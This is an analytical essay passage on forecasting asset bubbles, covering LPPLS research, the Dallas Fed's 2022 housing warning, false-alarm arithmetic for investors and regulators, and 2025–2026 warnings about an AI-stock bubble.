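In *Identification and critical time forecasting of real estate bubbles in the USA*, Ardila, Sanadgol and colleagues (2017) estimated critical times for 380 American metropolitan areas. They combined the LPPLS model with an index that summarises many economic variables, to separate the effect of feedback from that of fundamentals. They also compared how well the model described the data it was fitted to with how well it did on other data.

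This addresses one weakness of the earlier forecasts, which ignored interest rates, incomes and construction. But it is a backtest, and most of the 380 areas went through the same national boom and bust, so they amount to far fewer than 380 independent tests. A model could place hundreds of peaks correctly just by fitting the timing of that one event.

International data are better in this respect because countries do not all boom at the same time. In *Out-of-sample forecasting of housing bubble tipping points*, Ardila, Sanadgol and Sornette turned five statistical tests into yes-or-no warnings and checked whether these helped predict banking crises and the ends of housing bubbles in several countries. Three of the five were statistically significant predictors on data outside the estimation period. Two of these were tests for faster-than-exponential growth, and the third used the size of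 forecast errors. Simple rules that combined several warnings worked best.

This is the group's best evidence that accelerating house prices signal danger. It supports warning that risk has risen more than it supports predicting the quarter in which a bubble will end. The best results came from combining tests instead of relying on one formula.

### The Dallas Fed's warning

Economists who test for explosive growth without estimating when it will end also warned about housing, on 29 March 2022. Coulter, Grossman and colleagues wrote *Real-time market monitoring finds signs of brewing U.S. housing bubble* for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, though the views were their own. Their co-authors included Phillips and Shi, who had helped develop the test.

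They applied it to three measures, using data up to the third quarter of 2021:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| House prices after inflation | Explosive for more than five quarters in a row |
| Price-to-rent ratio, after removing the effects of income, rents and interest rates | Explosive in 2021 |
| Price-to-income ratio | Rising fast, but still below the threshold |

Coulter and colleagues thought the last measure might understate the problem because government payments during the pandemic had temporarily raised incomes. They did not expect a correction to be as damaging as the one in 2007–09, because households were in better financial shape and excessive borrowing did not appear to be driving the boom.

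Fortune (2022) put the annual increase in house prices at 19.2 per cent in January, compared with a maximum of 14.5 per cent before the 2008 crisis. In June one of the authors, Enrique Martínez-García, was still saying only that there might be a bubble (Lambert, 2022, *‘This might be a housing bubble,’ says Dallas Fed economist*).

National prices stopped rising that month, then fell by a few per cent until early 2023 as mortgage rates climbed from about 3 per cent to 7. In March 2023, Lambert (2023) reported in *Dallas Fed* that the bank's economists saw a modest correction but thought that tighter monetary policy than expected could cause a more severe one. The more severe correction did not happen, and prices started to rise again that spring. They reached new records in 2024 and 2025, although by late 2025 they were growing by less than 2 per cent a year, more slowly than consumer prices.

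Coulter and colleagues had not predicted a crash, so the absence of one does not make their forecast a false alarm. They were right that growth was unsustainable. Annual growth fell from about 20 per cent to zero in little more than a year, and three years later prices were still no higher after inflation than at their 2022 peak. This success is less impressive than it looks, because growth of 20 per cent a year would almost certainly have slowed anyway.

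It is harder to say whether there was a bubble. Rents rose much faster than house prices between 2022 and 2025, so the price-to-rent ratio fell without a large drop in prices. A bubble may have deflated slowly, or buyers in 2021 may have correctly expected higher rents and general inflation.

The diagnosis of abnormal growth is best judged correct, but no crash followed. It does not count as an early warning of a crash still to come, because it set no time limit and the market has already come through the steepest rise in mortgage rates in four decades. That rise should have caused a crash if the market had been as fragile as in 2006. Instead, sales of existing homes fell by about a third between 2021 and 2023, while most owners kept their low-rate mortgages and did not move.

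## Whether the signals are good enough to act on

A warning signal can beat chance and still be wrong most of the time, because crashes are rare. Suppose a crash starts in 5 per cent of periods, and an alarm sounds in 70 per cent of those periods and 10 per cent of the others. Over 1,000 periods, the alarm will catch 35 of the 50 crashes, but it will also sound in 95 of the 950 periods without one. So only 35 of the 130 alarms, about 27 per cent, will be correct.

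In the table, the catch rate stays at 70 per cent while the false-alarm rate varies. The last column is for an investor who sells at the alarm and stays out of the market for that period, assuming a crash would cost her 30 per cent.

| Quiet periods with an alarm | Alarms in 1,000 periods | Chance that an alarm means a crash | Gain without a crash at which selling stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
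| 1% | 45 | 79% | 111% |
| 5% | 83 | 42% | 22% |
| 10% | 130 | 27% | 11% |
| 20% | 225 | 16% | 6% |
| 30% | 320 | 11% | 4% |

Reducing false alarms helps more than catching more crashes. If an alarm caught every crash but still sounded in 10 per cent of quiet periods, only 34 per cent of its warnings would be correct. Halving the false alarms instead, without catching more crashes, would make 42 per cent of warnings correct. The absence of an alarm is also useful information, since a crash starts in fewer than 2 per cent of the periods without one.

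At a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, the investor avoids a 30 per cent loss in 27 per cent of cases and misses a gain in the other 73 per cent. If that gain would have been 11 per cent, the avoided losses and missed gains cancel out, before interest and trading costs. Missed gains are a problem for these methods because they look for steep or accelerating rises, and their false alarms therefore tend to come when staying invested pays best. In the theory of Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette, a seller gains nothing on average, however good the alarm is.

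Nobody knows the false-alarm rate of a real method precisely either. Twenty years contain about 38 quiet half-years, so a rate of 5 per cent would produce about two false alarms and a rate of 10 per cent about four. That difference could easily be luck, but the probability of a crash after an alarm is 42 per cent at the lower rate and 27 per cent at the higher one.

### The cost of leaving early

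If an investor sells at 100 one year before the peak, in a market rising by 20 per cent a year, the price must fall by 17 per cent from its peak of 120 before she can buy back at the price she sold for. If she sells two years before the peak, the price peaks at 144 and must fall by 31 per cent.

| Yearly rise before the peak | Fall needed if she left one year early | Fall needed if she left two years early |
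|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 17% |
| 20% | 17% | 31% |
| 40% | 29% | 49% |

If her cash earns 4 per cent a year, the fall she needs to break even shrinks from 31 per cent to 25. But a fall of that size is enough only if she buys at the very bottom, and she doesn't know when that will be either.

She could stay invested and insure herself with put options, but these expire. If three months of protection costs 1 per cent of her holdings, two years costs about 8 per cent, and none of those options will pay out if the crash comes in the third year.

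The dot-com bubble was much harder on people who were early. *How to spot a bubble bursting*, an article in *The Economist*, recalls that the investors Ray Dalio and Peter Lynch gave warnings in 1995 and Howard Marks in 1996. The Nasdaq index rose by nearly 1,100 per cent between 1995 and March 2000, then lost more than 80 per cent in two and a half years. Starting from 100, that is a rise to almost 1,200 and a fall to a little over 200, so the market at its lowest was still about twice as high as when the warnings began. (The figures fit the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies. The broader Nasdaq Composite rose less.)

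An investor who sold the Nasdaq Composite at about 1,750 in March 1998, two years before it peaked at 5,049, could have bought back at 1,114 in October 2002. Professional investors may not get four and a half years to be proved right. By 1999, George Soros's flagship fund had lost $700 million on bets against the market, and clients had withdrawn billions more.

Valuations help predict long-run returns, as Campbell and Shiller found. A chart in The Economist's *How to spot a bubble* shows the same pattern over ten years but no correlation over one year. The ten-year pattern may be enough for a pension fund deciding how much to hold in shares for a decade.

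### Trading on the signals

An investor doesn't need to predict when a bubble will end if she has a good enough rule for selling. Suppose a test for explosive growth first signals a bubble when a price has risen from 100 to 130, and stops signalling one when the price has fallen to 170 from a peak of 200. If she buys at 130 and sells at 170, she gains 31 per cent. If she loses 8 per cent on each false alarm, one such gain covers about three of them. The rule fails when prices fall faster than the test responds, and most of the industry crashes that Greenwood and colleagues studied included a fall of at least 20 per cent in a single month.

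Marc's (2020) master's thesis at Imperial College London, *Prediction of financial bubbles and backtesting of a trading strategy*, similarly uses the LPPLS model both to profit from bubbles as they grow and to get out before they burst. It proposes buying when the LPPLS confidence indicator detects a positive bubble, or when a second indicator, the trust indicator, suggests that an accelerating fall is about to end. Marc tested the strategy on past prices of several kinds of asset, often using Bitcoin as the example, and concluded that it worked.

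Marc changed the rules after the first results, adding an exit when the trust indicator gave a strong positive signal, then a method for setting the size of each trade from the asset's recent price swings. Improving a strategy on past data is normal, but the improved version needs to be tested on new data before its profits count as evidence.

The choice of benchmark matters even more for an asset like Bitcoin, which rose from about $1,000 at the start of 2017 to more than $10,000 in September 2020. Almost any rule that held Bitcoin for part of that time would have made money. It is more useful to compare a rule's return with the return from holding Bitcoin throughout, and with the returns of random rules that held it for the same share of the time. Trading costs can also erase a small advantage. A strategy that trades 20 times a year at 0.2 per cent a trade loses about 4 per cent a year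 to these costs.

Yan, Woodard and Sornette also tested trading on their alarms for rebounds in the S&P 500, again with settings chosen in hindsight, and took the results as further evidence of skill. The real bets described earlier, on Japanese bonds in 1995 and American shares in 1997, were made with money before the outcome was known, but two bets with opposite results are too few to show whether the signals are reliable.

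### What a bank regulator can do without a date

A bank regulator can act without knowing when the market will peak. It can require banks to fund more of their lending with shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Under the international rules known as Basel III, national authorities can set a countercyclical capital buffer, normally up to 2.5 per cent of a bank's risk-weighted assets. Banks usually get a year to meet an increase, and the authority can lower the requirement immediately when losses occur.

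Suppose, as an illustration, that the buffer costs the economy 0.1 per cent of a year's output each year it is in place, and saves 2 per cent if a crash comes. The regulator should then act whenever the chance of a crash in the coming year is above 5 per cent. Alarms that are right 27 per cent or 11 per cent of the time both easily meet that threshold. Being three years early costs 0.3 per cent of a year's output, far less than the 2 per cent saved when the crash comes.

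This is why a fragility signal can be useless to a trader but good enough for a regulator. The 2022 warning about American house prices was a reasonable basis for asking banks to be careful, even though no crash followed. Greenspan wanted near-certainty because his tool, a sharp rise in interest rates, was so damaging, but regulators can act on weaker evidence when their tools do less harm.

But if the buffer costs so little, regulators could keep it in place permanently and ignore the signals. Some have moved in this direction, including the Bank of England, which aims to keep its buffer at about 2 per cent in ordinary times. A signal then only helps regulators decide whether to raise the buffer above its usual level.

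The regulator also has to know when to relax its requirements. If it had done so in Las Vegas when accelerating growth ended, it would have relaxed them in 2004, just before the worst of the danger. A fall in share prices hurts banks mainly when somebody has borrowed against the shares or the businesses behind them, so the Basel rules tell authorities to look first at how fast lending has grown. Debt is part of the present boom. Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a Chinese analysis of 914 AI companies, estimates that AI-related bond issues exceed $680 billion.

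Randall (2026), in *Is the AI stock boom heading for a dot-com reckoning?*, reports that in August 2026 economists at the European Central Bank warned that a sharp correction in AI shares was increasingly likely, whether or not investors were being irrational. A regulator can use this kind of warning, which doesn't require predicting when the correction will come. In the economists' first account, investors are right that the technology may transform the economy. But as it spreads from a few companies to all of them, its risks become risks to the whole economy, which investors can't avoid by diversifying. They then demand a higher return, and prices fall. In the second account, investors are overconfident, and prices fall when their mood changes. The economists added that withdrawals from technology funds could force further sales, and that governments and central banks have less room to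 cushion a downturn than they had after 2000.

### AI-related shares in 2025 and 2026

Huxiu counts 58 public warnings of an AI bubble from central banks, international organisations and investment firms in 2025 and 2026, against fewer than ten in the previous decade. Investors who sold US shares in response to the early warnings have so far missed out on gains. The S&P 500 began 2025 at about 5,880. It was more than 30 per cent higher at its record close on 6 October 2026 and still 24 per cent higher on 4 December, at 7,297.07, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

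The decline since October has been much steeper in technology than elsewhere. On 2 November, Econbrowser's *Nasdaq Correction* (2026) put the Nasdaq 10 per cent below its peak and the S&P 500 only 4 per cent below. Lichtenberg's *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'* (2026) reports that the S&P 500 closed at 6,918.45 on 20 November, more than 10 per cent below its record for the first time in this decline. Five days later the Nasdaq 100 was down 19.5 per cent, according to a post cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nasdaq 100 sits just half a point from official bear market territory* (2026). By 4 December the S&P 500 had recovered part of its loss and was between 5 and 8.5 per cent below its record.

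Whether this is already a crash depends on the asset. By Huxiu's figures, the chipmaker Nvidia lost 46 per cent of its market value in seven weeks, which would meet the 40 per cent standard that Greenwood and colleagues applied to whole industries. The S&P 500 has had an ordinary correction. The causes are also disputable. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) attributes the fall on 4 December to reports that Nvidia would delay a quarterly filing and that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets. Someone who believes crashes are endogenous could call both triggers rather than causes.

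The highest estimated probability that a bubble exists comes from the index that Marco Grotteria of London Business School and Afonso Monteiro and Constantine Yannelis of Cambridge built from articles in *The Economist*. Wilkins reports that about 468,000 of the 796,000 articles substantively discussed financial markets. Techkoll's *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (2026) adds that the articles run from 1843 to 2013 and that the researchers examined 22 bubbles in ten countries. The reading for September 2026 therefore extends the index about 13 years past the articles it was built from.

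The 97 per cent figure came from only one of the three statistical models into which the researchers fed the scores. The other two gave about 40 per cent, according to Sputnik's *研究：AI金融泡沫概率最高达97%* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency's Chinese service. The result therefore ranges from serious doubt to near-certainty depending solely on the choice of model.

The finding about false alarms is more solid. On average, the articles implied a 20 per cent chance of a major collapse within six months, but one followed only 5.7 per cent of the time. *Business journalists and bubbles* (Roush, 2026) quotes a *Financial Times* column saying that the implied chance never fell below 12 per cent in 170 years. Someone who avoided shares whenever the press sounded worried would therefore never have owned any. The researchers claim that the press is informative when it is more worried than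 usual.

News reports disagree about how well that works. CFi's *AI股票9月泡沫概率高达97% 研报警示类似互联网泡沫* (2026) says the index caught 74 per cent of bubble periods, but Techkoll describes the 74 per cent as a share of comparisons. If each comparison was between a bubble period and a calm one, the index scores 0.74 on the scale that Bertschinger and Pfante used, where a useless signal scores 0.5. If its readings are normally distributed, an index with that score would catch only about 35 per cent of bubble periods while giving false alarms in 10 per cent of calm periods. To catch 74 per cent, it would have to give false alarms in about 40 per cent of calm periods.

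CFi also reports that the index reduces the error in forecasts of the Nasdaq's return over the next 12 months by 11 per cent. If the typical error is 25 percentage points, the index would reduce it to about 22, which is still too large to tell a good year from a bad one.

The title of the business school's own article, *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse* (Grotteria and Othen, 2026), goes further than an estimate that a bubble exists. The article appeared on 25 November, seven weeks after the S&P 500's record. The September reading could count as an advance warning of the autumn decline only if the researchers had made it public by early October.

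Ma reports that in September Ruchir Sharma, chairman of Rockefeller International, gave a trigger for the bubble's end rather than a date. Sharma said it could pop once the yield on ten-year American government bonds "decisively breaches" 5 per cent, because AI projects would become harder to fund. The yield was 5.02 per cent on 4 December, but he didn't say how far above 5 per cent it had to rise or how long it had to stay there.

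The table sets out what each of these warnings commits its author to.

| Warning | Event | Deadline | What would count as a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital Economics, first part | S&P 500 at 8,250 | End of 2026 | A close well away from 8,250 |
| Capital Economics, second part | S&P 500 down to 6,500 | End of 2027 | A close well away from 6,500 |
| Sharma | AI bubble could pop after yields pass 5% | None | Nothing, as worded |
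| European Central Bank economists | Sharp correction in AI shares | None | Nothing, as worded |
| Index based on *The Economist* | A bubble existed | September 2026 | No agreed test |
| Lamont | 70% chance that a bubble existed | November 2026 | No agreed test |

Lamont at least named conditions that would make him certain. According to Lichtenberg, they included a successful share sale by the AI company Anthropic and a wave of smaller companies going public, perhaps five a week. Anthropic raised $81 billion the next day, and its shares rose 17 per cent, then fell about 9 per cent the day after. People could still disagree about whether the sale was successful, even though the condition was this specific.

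Only Capital Economics gave levels and dates, though it gave no margin of error. If 5 per cent either way is allowed, its forecast for 2026 will be right if the index ends the year between about 7,840 and 8,660. To reach that range, the index would have to gain at least 7 per cent from its 4 December close in 18 trading days, which is unlikely but possible, so the forecast hasn't failed yet. The forecast for 2027 requires a fall of 11 per cent from the same close by the end of that year, and it could be right even if the 2026 forecast is wrong.

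An LPPLS forecast for these shares would be a valuable test if somebody had sealed it before 6 October, with a named index and a window of dates. Any LPPLS fit produced now is a backtest, and so is any test run now for explosive growth before the peak.

Forecasters can still put a prediction on record for what happens next. A natural choice is whether the S&P 500 will enter a bear market, meaning a close at least 20 per cent below the October record. That threshold is somewhere between 6,150 and 6,380. Chris Larkin of the broker E*Trade told Lichtenberg that five of the 15 corrections from record highs since 1983 had turned into bear markets. To be useful, a model's forecasts have to be more accurate than giving every correction a one-in-three chance of becoming a bear market.
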